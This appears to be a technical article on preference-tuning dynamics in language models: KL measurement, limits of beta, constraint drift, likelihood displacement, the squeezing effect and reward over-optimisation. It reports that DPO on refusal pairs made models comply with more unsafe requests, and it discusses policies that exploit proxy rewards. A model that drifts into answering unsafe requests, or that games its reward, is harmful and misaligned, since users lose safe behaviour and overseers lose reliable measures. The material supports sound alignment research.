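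These standard deviations look small because the figures appear to be averages over all 512 prompts. If the errors on different prompts are independent, the simple estimator's standard deviation for one response to one prompt would be about 3.6, more than half of the KL. An estimate from a few generations is therefore of little use for comparing two checkpoints that differ by 1 or 2 log units.

None of these formulas can measure KL from fixed text. A developer could easily apply k3 to the log-probabilities of chosen responses and get a reassuringly positive number. PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the manual page for one implementation, warns that the result doesn't estimate KL in either direction if the tokens come from any source other than the sampled model. On the chosen response in the example, k3 gives 0.19 for policy 1, 2.39 for policy 2 and zero for policy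 3, while the true KL values are 0.16, 0.36 and 0.65.

### A limit that holds for the exact optimum

In theory, β limits how far preference tuning can move a model. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, give a short proof for the policy π* that exactly maximises the KL-penalised objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{*} \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \frac{\Delta r}{\beta}$$

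Here Δr is the average reward of the optimal policy's responses minus that of the reference model's. The objective could select the reference model itself, whose penalty is zero, so its score is its average reward. The optimal policy must score at least as high, so its average reward minus β times its KL can't be less than the reference model's average reward. Rearranging gives the bound. For example, if optimisation raises the average reward by 0.5 at β = 0.1, the KL can't exceed 5.

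We can also calculate how loose the bound is. Under DPO's relation between reward and log-ratio, Δr/β equals the sum of the KL divergences between the policy and the reference in both directions. For policy 1, this sum is 0.16 + 0.19 = 0.35, about twice its actual KL from the reference.

Policies 2 and 3 also satisfy the bound if we calculate Δr from the rewards implied by their own log-ratios, because any policy is the exact optimum for some reward function. The bound therefore restricts a policy only if something other than the policy determines the reward. A separate reward model can score every response, but preference pairs determine much less of the reward. In the example, they show that the chosen response is better than the rejected one and provide no information about C or D, so the loss can't distinguish policy 1 from policy 3.

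Finite data makes this worse, because the loss on a pair with a single verdict is not minimised at ln 8. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) analyses a dataset in which no response appears in more than one pair. It proves that the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's, relative to the reference model, goes to infinity at every global minimum of the DPO loss, however large β is. Some of these minima put nearly all their probability on responses absent from the training data. Policy 2 is already close to such a solution, with 95.5 per cent of its probability on C and D.

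This happens because the two methods apply their penalties to different responses. Reinforcement learning samples from the policy during training, so if the policy begins to favour an unusual response, that response will appear in the samples and incur the penalty. DPO compares the policy with the reference model only on the responses in the dataset. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) gives counterexamples, for DPO and a related method called IPO, in which KL(policy, reference) has no upper limit because the reference model gives almost no probability to some possible responses.

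Suppose a fifth response has a probability of one in a billion under the reference model, and a policy moves half of its probability to that response, halving the probability of every other response. The policy's KL from the reference is about 9.7. The chosen and rejected gains are both −0.69, so the margin gain is zero and the loss is the same as before training.

According to *The Importance of Online Data*, the common claim that DPO is equivalent to reinforcement learning from human feedback relies on the unrealistic assumption that the policy's log-ratios match the true reward for every possible response, including those outside the data. Yamamoto and Kawahara similarly qualify their own bound, noting that a policy can overshoot the optimum if it is trained for too long. Developers therefore can't infer a DPO model's KL from β and have to measure it on samples.

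### Distance has no direction

Even an exact KL wouldn't show whether a model had changed for the better, because KL is never negative. Judging that requires a separate criterion. In *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*, Liu and Yan (2026) studied preference pairs in which each response also has its own score, for instance for length or correctness. They call a pair a conflict pair if the chosen response has the worse score. In HelpSteer2, a dataset of helpfulness ratings, the chosen response was the longer one in 57 per cent of pairs. In pairs they built from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, the preferred solution was the one with the more detailed explanation, and it was the incorrect one in 71 per cent of pairs.

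Liu and Yan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, with DPO at β = 0.1 on six datasets, and varied the average weight of the conflict pairs from 0 (training ignores them) to 1 (ordinary DPO). For each pair, they calculated an expected cost, which is the average cost of the two responses weighted by the relative probabilities that the model gives them. Constraint drift is the policy's expected cost minus the reference model's.

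| Dataset | Cost | Conflict pairs | Drift at weight 0 | Drift at weight 0.5 | Drift at weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Length in characters | 57% | −46 | −15 | +20 |
| GSM8K | Incorrect answer | 71% | −0.138 | +0.029 | +0.059 |
| ARC (science questions) | Incorrect answer | 58% | −0.116 | −0.006 | +0.019 |
| Math-Calc | Incorrect answer | 56% | −0.136 | 0.000 | +0.026 |
| TL;DR (summaries) | Length in characters | 58% | −5.1 | +0.3 | +1.0 |
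| PKU-SafeRLHF | Safety cost | 2.5% | −0.004 | −0.003 | −0.003 |

On five of the six datasets, removing the conflict pairs changed the sign of the drift, although the starting model, the loss and β were the same. On GSM8K, for example, ordinary DPO shifted probability towards incorrect solutions, while DPO without the conflict pairs shifted it towards correct ones. KL from the reference would be positive in all of these runs.

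A model can change even when its measured drift is zero. On Math-Calc, whose preferences favour solutions with more calculation, the drift at a weight of 0.5 was zero to three decimal places, but the chosen response's average share of a pair's probability rose from 0.42 to 0.62. The policy learned the preference, and the effects on correctness cancelled out.

The direction of the drift was largely predictable before training. Liu and Yan divide the total cost difference in pairs where the chosen response has the better score by the total for the conflict pairs. A ratio below 1 predicts that ordinary DPO will raise the cost. The ratio was below 1 on all five datasets where the cost rose, but not on PKU-SafeRLHF, where conflict pairs are rare. It was less accurate as an estimate of the weight at which drift should be zero. For Math-Calc it gave 0.80, but the measured drift reached zero at about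 0.50.

The signs of the drift figures are more reliable than their sizes. Elsewhere in the paper, the drift for ordinary DPO on HelpSteer2 is +59 characters, not the +20 in the table, and the figures for GSM8K, ARC and Math-Calc are also two to three times as large. It is also unclear how much of the drift would show up in the model's answers. Liu and Yan's method, which gives conflict pairs less weight and adjusts the loss during training, reduced the HelpSteer2 drift from +59 to +18.7, but an automated judge comparing answers from the two models called 75.5 per cent of the comparisons a tie.

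This is partly because drift, like the gains, is computed on fixed text. It depends only on how the policy divides probability between the two responses in a pair. In the four-response example, suppose the chosen response is 100 characters longer than the rejected one. The reference model divides the pair's probability equally, and all three policies give eight-ninths of it to the chosen response, so the drift is +39 characters for each. But policy 3 now writes C 77 per cent of the time, so the average length of its answers depends mainly on the length of C.

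## Why can preferred responses become less probable when training succeeds?

The DPO loss depends only on the margin gain, so it can fall while both responses become less probable. Razin and colleagues call it likelihood displacement when training lowers the loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the chosen responses in the training data, making the average chosen gain negative. They call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

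The form of the loss allows displacement but doesn't explain why it happens. Half of the loss pushes the chosen response's probability up, so something in the model must overcome that push.

### How one update affects both responses

The gradient of a response's log-probability is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises that log-probability fastest. Write g_c for the gradient of the chosen response and g_r for that of the rejected one. Differentiating the DPO loss on a single pair gives

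$$\nabla L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta M)\,(g_c - g_r)$$

Gradient descent moves the parameters a small step along g_c − g_r. If s is the learning rate multiplied by βσ(−βM), the gains change by approximately

$$\Delta G_c \approx s\left(\|g_c\|^2 - g_c \cdot g_r\right), \qquad \Delta G_r \approx s\left(g_c \cdot g_r - \|g_r\|^2\right), \qquad \Delta M \approx s\,\|g_c - g_r\|^2$$

The change in the margin gain can't be negative, so a small enough step never narrows the margin of the pair it trains on. But the change in the chosen gain can have either sign. Its first term raises the chosen response's log-probability, while the dot product g_c · g_r is the amount by which lowering the rejected response also lowers the chosen one. This dot product is large if the same parameters control both responses, and the chosen response becomes less probable if it exceeds the first term. For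 example, if g_c has length 1, g_r has length 2 and their dot product is 1.6, the chosen response's log-probability changes by −0.6s, the rejected response's by −2.4s and the margin by +1.8s.

The dot product of two gradients can't exceed the product of their lengths, so the chosen response can become less probable only if the rejected response has the longer gradient. Overlap between the responses is therefore necessary for a fall but not sufficient. Rejected responses often do have longer gradients. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses makes many of their tokens nearly certain, and these tokens contribute little to the gradient because their probability has little room to rise. A rejected response with more tokens also tends to have a longer gradient.

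Shared wording is one source of overlap. Suppose the chosen solution to a problem ends with "so the answer is 7" and the rejected one with "so the answer is 6". Lowering the rejected solution's probability makes "so the answer is" less probable after a wrong calculation. If the model represents the right and wrong calculations similarly, the phrase also becomes less probable after the right one. Words that come before the two responses diverge, however, have the same context in both, so their gradients cancel in g_c − g_r, and their probability can rise or fall without affecting the margin.

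### Displacement with a single token

Earlier explanations attributed displacement to limited model capacity, multiple training examples, multi-token responses or the initial fine-tuning. Razin and colleagues tested for it with most of these factors removed. They took prompts from the Persona dataset, which ask a model whether it agrees with a statement, and fine-tuned three small open models to give a preferred one-word answer. Each DPO run then used one prompt and one pair of single-token answers. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

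| Model | Trained preference | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another form of "no"; several forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other forms of "no"; "yes", "Yeah" |
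| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other forms of "sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The other forms differ only in capitalisation or a leading space. In Llama-3-8B, a fall in the chosen response's probability from 0.99 to 0.03 is a chosen gain of about −3.5, but the probability went to tokens with the same meaning. In OLMo-1B, training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" gave a chosen gain of about −4.4 and made "Yes" much more probable. The two chosen gains are similar, but only the second run pushed the model towards the opposite answer. Displacement also occurred in models without the initial fine-tuning, and with IPO instead of DPO.

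Razin and colleagues explain the pattern by looking at the last step of a language model's calculation, where it computes the probability of each token. The model represents the text so far as a list of numbers called the hidden embedding, and each token in its vocabulary has its own list, called an unembedding. A token's score is the dot product of its unembedding and the hidden embedding, and the model converts the scores into probabilities. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the "No" unembedding minus the "Never" unembedding. The subtraction cancels whatever the two unembeddings have in common, which may include most of what makes both words negative.

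Suppose one entry in the unembeddings represents negativity, with a value of 2 for "No", 3 for "Never" and −2 for "Yes", and that "No" and "Never" are identical in every other entry. Subtracting the unembedding of "Never" from that of "No" gives −1 in the negativity entry and 0 elsewhere. Moving the hidden embedding by this difference lowers the score of "No" by 2 and the score of "Never" by 3, and raises the score of "Yes" by 2. If these are the only three tokens, and their probabilities start at 0.8 for "No", 0.1 for "Never" and 0.1 for "Yes", they become 0.13, 0.006 and 0.87 respectively. The margin gain is +1, as intended when "No" is preferred to "Never", but "Yes" is now the most likely answer.

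### Predicting displacement in longer responses

Longer responses have a hidden embedding at every position. Let H_c be the sum of these embeddings over the chosen response and H_r the sum over the rejected one. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_c \cdot H_r - \|H_c\|^2$$

This has the same form as the condition for a fall in the chosen response's probability, with summed embeddings instead of gradients. The derivation treats hidden embeddings as parameters that training can change freely. It also sets to 1 a group of coefficients that were mostly positive in the models and datasets checked. Both are large simplifications, so the score needed to be tested experimentally.

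"Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES score, took 512 pairs from around each of five points in the ranking, from lowest to highest, and ran DPO separately on each subset. In every model tested, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell more on subsets with higher scores. On the lowest-scoring subsets, the chosen responses became more probable. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, didn't predict the fall, and neither did the similarity of the two responses' final hidden embeddings. Shared wording may contribute to the fall, but measuring it is a poor way to find the pairs responsible.

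Response length may explain part of the score's success. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99 per cent of the dot products between hidden embeddings were positive, so each extra token in the rejected response tends to raise the score. If every hidden embedding were the same unit vector, a pair with T_c tokens in the preferred response and T_r in the rejected one would score T_c(T_r − T_c), which is positive whenever the rejected response is longer. Razin and colleagues noticed that high-scoring pairs often had longer rejected responses, and normalised the score for length in their safety experiment.

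### Training on refusals that reduced refusals

In that experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct solely to refuse unsafe requests, though the models' developers had already trained them to refuse many. For each unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark, they sampled two responses from the model itself, and a judge model labelled each as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred over other responses, and if both responses were of the same type, a reward model picked the better one.

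DPO reduced the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama, with similar falls on held-out prompts. The loss improved throughout. Both responses were refusals in more than 70 per cent of the pairs, so most of the data resembled the preference for "No" over "Never". Lowering the probability of one refusal also lowered that of the other, and some of the probability went to answers that complied.

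The CHES score supports this explanation. Pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have higher length-normalised scores than pairs with one of each. Training on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Using a smaller dataset could have made refusal rates fall less, but is less likely to have made them rise. The low-scoring pairs also tend to contrast a refusal with an unsafe answer, so they train refusal more directly.

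Razin and colleagues trained separately on the pairs with two refusals and the pairs with two non-refusals, and refusal rates fell in both cases. If displacement simply moved probability away from the type of response in the pair, training on two non-refusals should have made refusals more probable. The similarity of the two responses therefore seems to predict that the chosen response will become less probable more reliably than it predicts which responses will become more probable.

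### Squeezing towards the most probable answer

A different mechanism, which Ren and Sutherland (2024) call the squeezing effect, comes from the part of each update that lowers the rejected response's probability. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* tracks how each update changes the probabilities of many responses, including some that never appear in the training data.

Suppose training lowers the probability p of one token in a given context. If the tokens' scores can move independently, a step of size η lowers that token's score by η(1 − p) and raises each other token's score by η times its probability. Among the other tokens, the most probable one gets the largest increase. The table shows a step of size 1 for four tokens.

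| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| After pushing down D | 0.957 | 0.028 | 0.013 | 0.002 |
| After pushing down A | 0.886 | 0.069 | 0.034 | 0.011 |

Pushing down D, which was already improbable, frees less than one percentage point of probability, but A gains almost six. The rest comes from B and C, which lose more than half of their probability even though training never targeted them. When training pushes down A instead, B, C and D all gain probability. Mouiche and Bahi similarly conclude that negative updates are not inherently harmful, but become harmful when the rejected response is already very improbable.

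DPO pushes the chosen response up while pushing the rejected response down. If both pushes act on tokens in the same context, their side effects on other tokens cancel exactly, so squeezing must come from positions after the two responses diverge. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the interaction between the two pushes makes real training more complicated than their one-token analysis.

Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, on 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback or from a public dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. They tracked the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, paraphrases of both by ChatGPT, and unrelated sentences. All of these log-probabilities fell during DPO. To find out where the probability had gone, they measured the log-probability of the model's most probable token at each position in the chosen responses.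 The total for these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. This was faster than the rise in the chosen responses' log-probability during supervised fine-tuning, from −130 to −90.

These favoured tokens may not form a good or even coherent response, because each follows the text of the chosen response rather than the previous favoured token. Ren and Sutherland suggest that increasing confidence in these tokens could explain why some models repeat phrases after preference tuning. They also tested the mechanism by making rejected responses more probable before DPO. The probabilities of the other responses then fell more slowly, as expected from the squeezing effect.

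The problem occurs in GRPO as well as DPO. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that compares several sampled answers to the same question. Deng, Ren and colleagues found in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* that the probability of correct answers sometimes rose only slightly during training, or fell.

### Suppression and dispersion

A third account comes from Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, who describe a sequence of events. The probability of the rejected response drops sharply, training turns into mere suppression of that response, and the probability of unseen responses rises as both responses in the pair fall. Their argument starts from the derivatives of the DPO loss with respect to the two probabilities:

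$$\frac{\partial L / \partial \pi(y_r \mid x)}{\partial L / \partial \pi(y_c \mid x)} = -\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi(y_r \mid x)}$$

If the chosen response is a thousand times as probable as the rejected one, the derivative for the rejected response is a thousand times as large. As the rejected response's probability approaches zero, its derivative goes to infinity and the derivative for the chosen response goes to zero.

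This asymmetry arises mostly from measuring the gradients with respect to probabilities instead of log-probabilities. Training changes parameters, and the derivatives of the loss with respect to the two log-probabilities are always equal and opposite, at −βσ(−βM) for the chosen response and +βσ(−βM) for the rejected one. When the rejected response becomes very improbable, both shrink together. Consistent with this, *3D-Properties* reports in an appendix that the gradients on individual tokens' scores are of the same scale for both responses. The ratio correctly describes how sensitive the loss is to a tiny absolute change in the probability of an improbable response, but it doesn't show that the upward push disappears while the downward push persists. To explain why the chosen response becomes less probable, Yan and colleagues also have to appeal to the tokens and patterns that the two responses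 share.

Their small-scale experiment shows the sequence they describe. They trained a three-layer network with 4 prompts and 10 possible responses, two of which never appeared in a preference pair. The chosen responses first became more probable and later declined, while the two unseen responses gained. The effect was mildest when both chosen and rejected responses were fairly probable at the start. With only two unseen responses, however, it is hard to tell whether probability spreads out or concentrates on one favoured response.

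### Predictions that conflict

In all three accounts, the push against the rejected response causes displacement, and the displaced probability can go to responses that no judge has compared. The accounts differ in their predictions of which data will cause the most displacement and what the model will write afterwards.

| Account | Worst case for displacement | Where the probability goes |
|---|---|---|
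| Razin and colleagues | The model represents the two responses similarly | Responses aligned with the difference between the two |
| Ren and Sutherland | The rejected response is already improbable and the model is confident | The response the model already favours |
| Yan and colleagues | The rejected response's probability falls quickly | Unseen responses, at random |

Some researchers treat the first two as the same phenomenon. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement" for one effect, and traces it to prediction errors that grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. Ren and Sutherland also say their conclusions align with those of Razin and colleagues. But squeezing does not easily explain the one-token experiments. The preferred token started with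 an average probability of 0.65 or more, so it was generally the most probable token, and pushing down another token should have raised its probability further. Instead its probability fell, in one case from 0.99 to 0.03. Ren and Sutherland prove their result for logistic regression, in which the representation of the input is fixed, whereas the explanation by Razin and colleagues depends on the hidden embedding changing. The two mechanisms are probably distinct and can occur in the same run.

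The accounts also differ on whether it helps to train on responses sampled from the model itself, known as on-policy data. Ren and Sutherland expect less squeezing because such responses start out more probable, and Yan and colleagues expect milder effects for a similar reason. But displacement was severe in the refusal experiment, which used on-policy pairs. When Razin and colleagues trained on human-labelled responses from a range of other models, the chosen responses became more probable. Sampling from one model reduces squeezing but can produce pairs that are nearly alike, such as two refusals.

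Yan and colleagues' results on mathematics problems support the same conclusion. They trained two Baichuan2 models, with 13 and 33 billion parameters, on pairs that combined responses from Baichuan2-33B, solutions supplied with the dataset and responses from an older Qwen model. The table gives the gains per token, calculated from their log-probabilities, and the share of test answers that GPT-4 gave full marks.

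| Chosen / rejected | Chosen gain, 13B | Rejected gain, 13B | Full marks, 13B | Chosen gain, 33B | Rejected gain, 33B | Full marks, 33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | – | 6.0% | – | – | 25.7% |
| Baichuan / Baichuan | −0.050 | −0.059 | 7.9% | −0.003 | −0.004 | 29.9% |
| Dataset / Baichuan | +0.051 | −0.306 | 4.8% | +0.158 | −0.073 | 29.2% |
| Baichuan / Qwen | +0.068 | −0.174 | 4.3% | +0.002 | −0.313 | 28.2% |
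| Dataset / Qwen | +0.085 | −0.116 | 3.2% | +0.057 | −0.078 | 28.6% |

In both models, only the on-policy pairs had a negative chosen gain. The probability of rejected responses fell most slowly with these pairs, as Yan and colleagues predicted, but in the runs where it fell faster, the chosen responses didn't become less probable. Fast suppression of rejected responses is therefore not enough to cause displacement, at least in the single pass through the data that these runs made.

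### A theorem under which the chosen response should rise

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition for when a response should become more probable. A response's true winning probability is its average chance of beating the responses it is paired with in the data. Its model-implied winning probability is the average of σ(β × margin gain) over the same comparisons, with the response treated as the chosen one. According to the paper's theorem, one step of gradient descent raises the response's probability if the true value is higher than the implied value, and lowers it if the true value is lower. The size of the change is proportional to the gap between the two values.

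At the start of training, every margin gain is zero and every implied winning probability is 0.5, so a response that wins more than half of its comparisons should become more probable. Its probability can fall later if training overshoots. For example, if a response wins three of five comparisons but its implied winning probability has reached 0.7, the next step should make the response less probable, because 0.7 overestimates its win rate of 0.6.

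In many preference datasets, though, each response appears in only one pair. The observed winning probability of a chosen response is then 1, and the implied probability is always below 1, so the theorem predicts that the response will become more probable at every step. The one-token experiments contradict this prediction. The theorem fails there because its formula for the change in a response's probability includes only that response's own gradient and omits the dot product with the other response's gradient, as if each probability could change independently.

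Kim and colleagues recognise this limitation. When they trained for one step on a single pair, the chosen response became more probable and the rejected one less so, as predicted, but a response with a similar meaning to the chosen one also became more probable. When they trained on many pairs at once, many chosen responses became less probable. They attribute this partly to semantic correlations, through which an update on one response also changes the probabilities of others. The theorem is a useful baseline because if a chosen response becomes less probable despite winning its only comparison, other responses must have affected it.

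In *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) report the same ratio of gradients as *3D-Properties* and call the imbalance the root cause of DPO's weaknesses. They also make the assumption of independence explicit by assuming that the gradients of different responses' scores are almost perpendicular. Under this assumption, an update on a pair moves the two scores by equal and opposite amounts, which always makes the chosen response more probable, so the imbalance alone can't produce displacement from a single pair. Ma and colleagues defend the assumption partly by arguing that random directions in a very large parameter space are nearly perpendicular. But DPO trains on pairs of answers to the same question, which are hardly random with respect to each other. They also report a slightly negative average correlation, but an average over many responses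 can hide strong overlap within particular pairs.

### When a negative chosen gain is harmless

A prompt usually has many good answers, and the chosen response is only one of them. Suppose there are 1,000 equally good answers with a probability of 0.0005 each, and bad answers share the remaining 0.5. Training raises 100 of the good answers to 0.009 each and lowers the other 900 to one in a million each, so the total probability of a good answer rises from 0.5 to about 0.9. But if the chosen responses are a random selection of the good answers, their average chosen gain is −5.3. The model's answers are better on average, though less varied, which may matter for some uses.

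Razin and colleagues think displacement is often benign in general instruction tuning, because DPO has improved many models' instruction following and benchmark scores. They infer this from the results of training, since few studies have traced where the probability went. The Baichuan runs support this view more directly, because in both models the on-policy pairs produced the only negative chosen gains and also the highest share of full marks. The 33-billion-parameter model's chosen gain was so close to zero that it hardly counts as displacement, so the 13-billion-parameter model is the better example.

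Chosen responses should also become somewhat less probable if the model was fine-tuned on them before preference tuning, because their average gain then approximates a negative KL divergence. *MaPPO* (2025) describes this argument as showing that DPO "inevitably lowers the likelihood of the chosen response", which is too strong. The chosen gain was positive when the chosen responses were the dataset's own solutions, to which the Baichuan models assigned much lower probability than to their own answers.

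If a different model wrote the chosen responses, they may be so improbable under the policy that a further fall has no direct effect on what the policy writes. A response with a log-probability of −150 or −160 will practically never appear in its output. A fall of 10 log units matters only if it extends to responses that the policy does write. In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, paraphrases of the chosen response fell faster than the chosen response itself, so the lost probability didn't go to those equivalent answers. Displacement may therefore still be harmful when the chosen text was improbable to begin with.

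The refusal experiment could identify catastrophic displacement because a judge model can sort answers to an unsafe request into refusals and non-refusals. Answers to open-ended questions can't be sorted so simply, and Razin and colleagues do not determine where the probability goes in those cases, leaving that to future work.

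## Do the gains show when a model has been trained too long?

The gains only partly show when a model has been trained too long. In several experiments, the chosen gain fell while the model's answers were improving and kept falling after they began to get worse, so a fall alone doesn't show when to stop. Researchers call the second phase over-optimisation, in which further training improves the training objective while the quality it stands for declines. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes this as an extreme case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value once people optimise for it.

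### The curve of quality against KL

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurement of this decline, for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as true quality (the gold score). They had this model label 100,000 pairs of responses and used most of the pairs to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

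As the policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of KL(policy, reference), they found that two formulas fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

The first formula is for reinforcement learning, and the second is for best-of-n sampling, which leaves the model unchanged, generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The constants a and b depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) in the first formula and at d = a/(2b) in the second. Whatever the constants, the score returns to its starting value when the KL reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak in reinforcement learning, and 4 times in best-of-n.

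Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (a KL of about 6). They then tested it at n = 60,000 (a KL of about 10), and it predicted the result. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

Larger proxies and more preference data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely improved on chance. Training for four passes over the same data instead of one made no difference, but using four times as much data helped substantially. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL. Adding a KL penalty worked like early stopping, because it made KL grow more slowly but didn't improve the gold score at a given KL. Gao and colleagues caution that the effect of the penalty may depend on their training settings.

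The curve gives no KL value at which every developer should stop. Best-of-n sampling improved and then declined at much smaller KL values than reinforcement learning did. A policy can also change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases KL without affecting either score.

### The same curve without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether this problem also affects DPO, which has no separate reward model to exploit. They also tested two other methods that train directly on preference pairs. IPO uses a squared loss that aims for a fixed margin gain, and SLiC uses a hinge loss that stops pushing once the margin gain is large enough. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β for each loss. They then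 used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset, at four checkpoints during a single pass through the data and again at the end.

With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. In runs with a weak constraint on KL, it typically peaked after only a quarter of the data, then declined while KL continued to rise. These runs had not yet repeated any pair, so repetition can't explain the decline. The 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL values than the others and began to over-optimise almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to over-optimisation, and with IPO its win rate showed little or no decline. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer summaries did not remove the problem.

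The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in the square root of KL fitted about as well as the formula. The data are therefore clearer evidence that win rates rise and then fall than that they follow this particular formula.

Rafailov and colleagues also plotted the win rate against the square root of the average fall in chosen log-probability on held-out pairs, and the curve had the same shape. This fall approximates KL(reference, policy) because the standard procedure fine-tunes the reference model on the chosen responses before preference tuning. The chosen gain was therefore negative on both sides of the peak, so its sign could not have shown which side a checkpoint was on.

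Rafailov and colleagues conclude that in this procedure a fall in the probability of chosen responses is not necessarily a problem and is even needed for improvement. This conclusion shouldn't be extended to models that start far from the chosen responses. For example, the larger Baichuan model discussed earlier solved more mathematics problems after runs with a positive chosen gain.

### Likelihood and win probability

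Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) made the most detailed study of this relationship in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained two versions of Command R, an instruction-tuned model from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The two datasets were UltraFeedback, with 62,600 training pairs, and a private collection of more than 100,000 pairs that included multilingual conversation, code, safety and tool use. They compared DPO, IPO and a hinge loss with an added term that keeps chosen responses probable, tried six settings of each, and made at most one pass through the data.

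The models answered 433 varied prompts. A reward model scored each answer and the answer of a competitor, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the difference in scores was converted into a win probability, which served as the measure of quality. The reward model is therefore also a proxy for human preference, although it ranked first on a public benchmark of reward models.

They report the average log-probability per token of held-out chosen responses, without subtracting the reference model's value. That value is the same for all checkpoints that started from the same model, so ranking them by likelihood gives the same order as ranking them by chosen gain per token. Ranking them by perplexity gives the reverse order, provided the exponential is taken after averaging.

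In both models, the best win probabilities tended to occur at intermediate likelihoods. A quadratic curve fitted the relationship with about 24 per cent less error than a straight line for the 7B model and about 26 per cent less for the 35B model. This is only modest evidence, because a quadratic can never fit worse than a line. Stronger evidence is that the checkpoints combining a high likelihood for chosen responses with a low likelihood for rejected ones were not the best. In the DPO and IPO runs with very large gaps between these likelihoods, win probability fell after about 1,000 steps. Answer length doesn't seem to explain the result, because its correlation with likelihood was weak in both models (−0.11 and 0.20) and not statistically significant.

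Shi and colleagues attribute the result to diversity. An open-ended prompt has many good answers, and a model that gives very high probability to the wording of the chosen ones has less probability left for the others. Runs with lower likelihoods produced a wider variety of word sequences across prompts, and early in training, greater variety accompanied a higher win probability. Later, variety kept increasing but win probability fell. They think the fall came from irrelevant or nonsensical tokens in the answers. Variety, distance from the starting model and training time all increased together in these runs, so the experiment can't establish that variety caused the early improvement.

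On factual questions, higher likelihood was associated with better answers. Shi and colleagues tested the models on two collections of trivia and search questions, scoring each answer by its word overlap with a reference answer. Some of the difference in scores reflected only style. When asked where Dakar is on the world map, a model that answered "Senegal" scored 100 per cent, while a correct two-sentence answer that named Senegal scored 8.7 per cent. But the trend was similar when GPT-4o judged whether the answers were correct, though scores were higher overall. A fall in likelihood can therefore accompany better open-ended answers and worse factual recall in the same model.

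### Entropy as a warning

Because the chosen gain can fall both before and after quality peaks, a developer needs another measurement to detect the change. Shi and colleagues suggest the entropy of the ten most probable next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{10} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A higher value means the probability is more evenly spread. A simplified example with three tokens shows why it can help. Token A is the next token in the chosen response.

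| Stage | A | B | C | Log-probability of A | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.36 | 1.16 |
| Later | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.92 | 1.52 |
| Much later | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | −3.00 | 0.57 |

The log-probability of A falls at both steps. Entropy first rises, because the model spreads its probability over more alternatives, and then falls, because most of the probability has moved to B. B may not have been approved by any judge. The squeezing effect that Ren and Sutherland describe, in which probability collects on the model's most likely token, could produce the second step.

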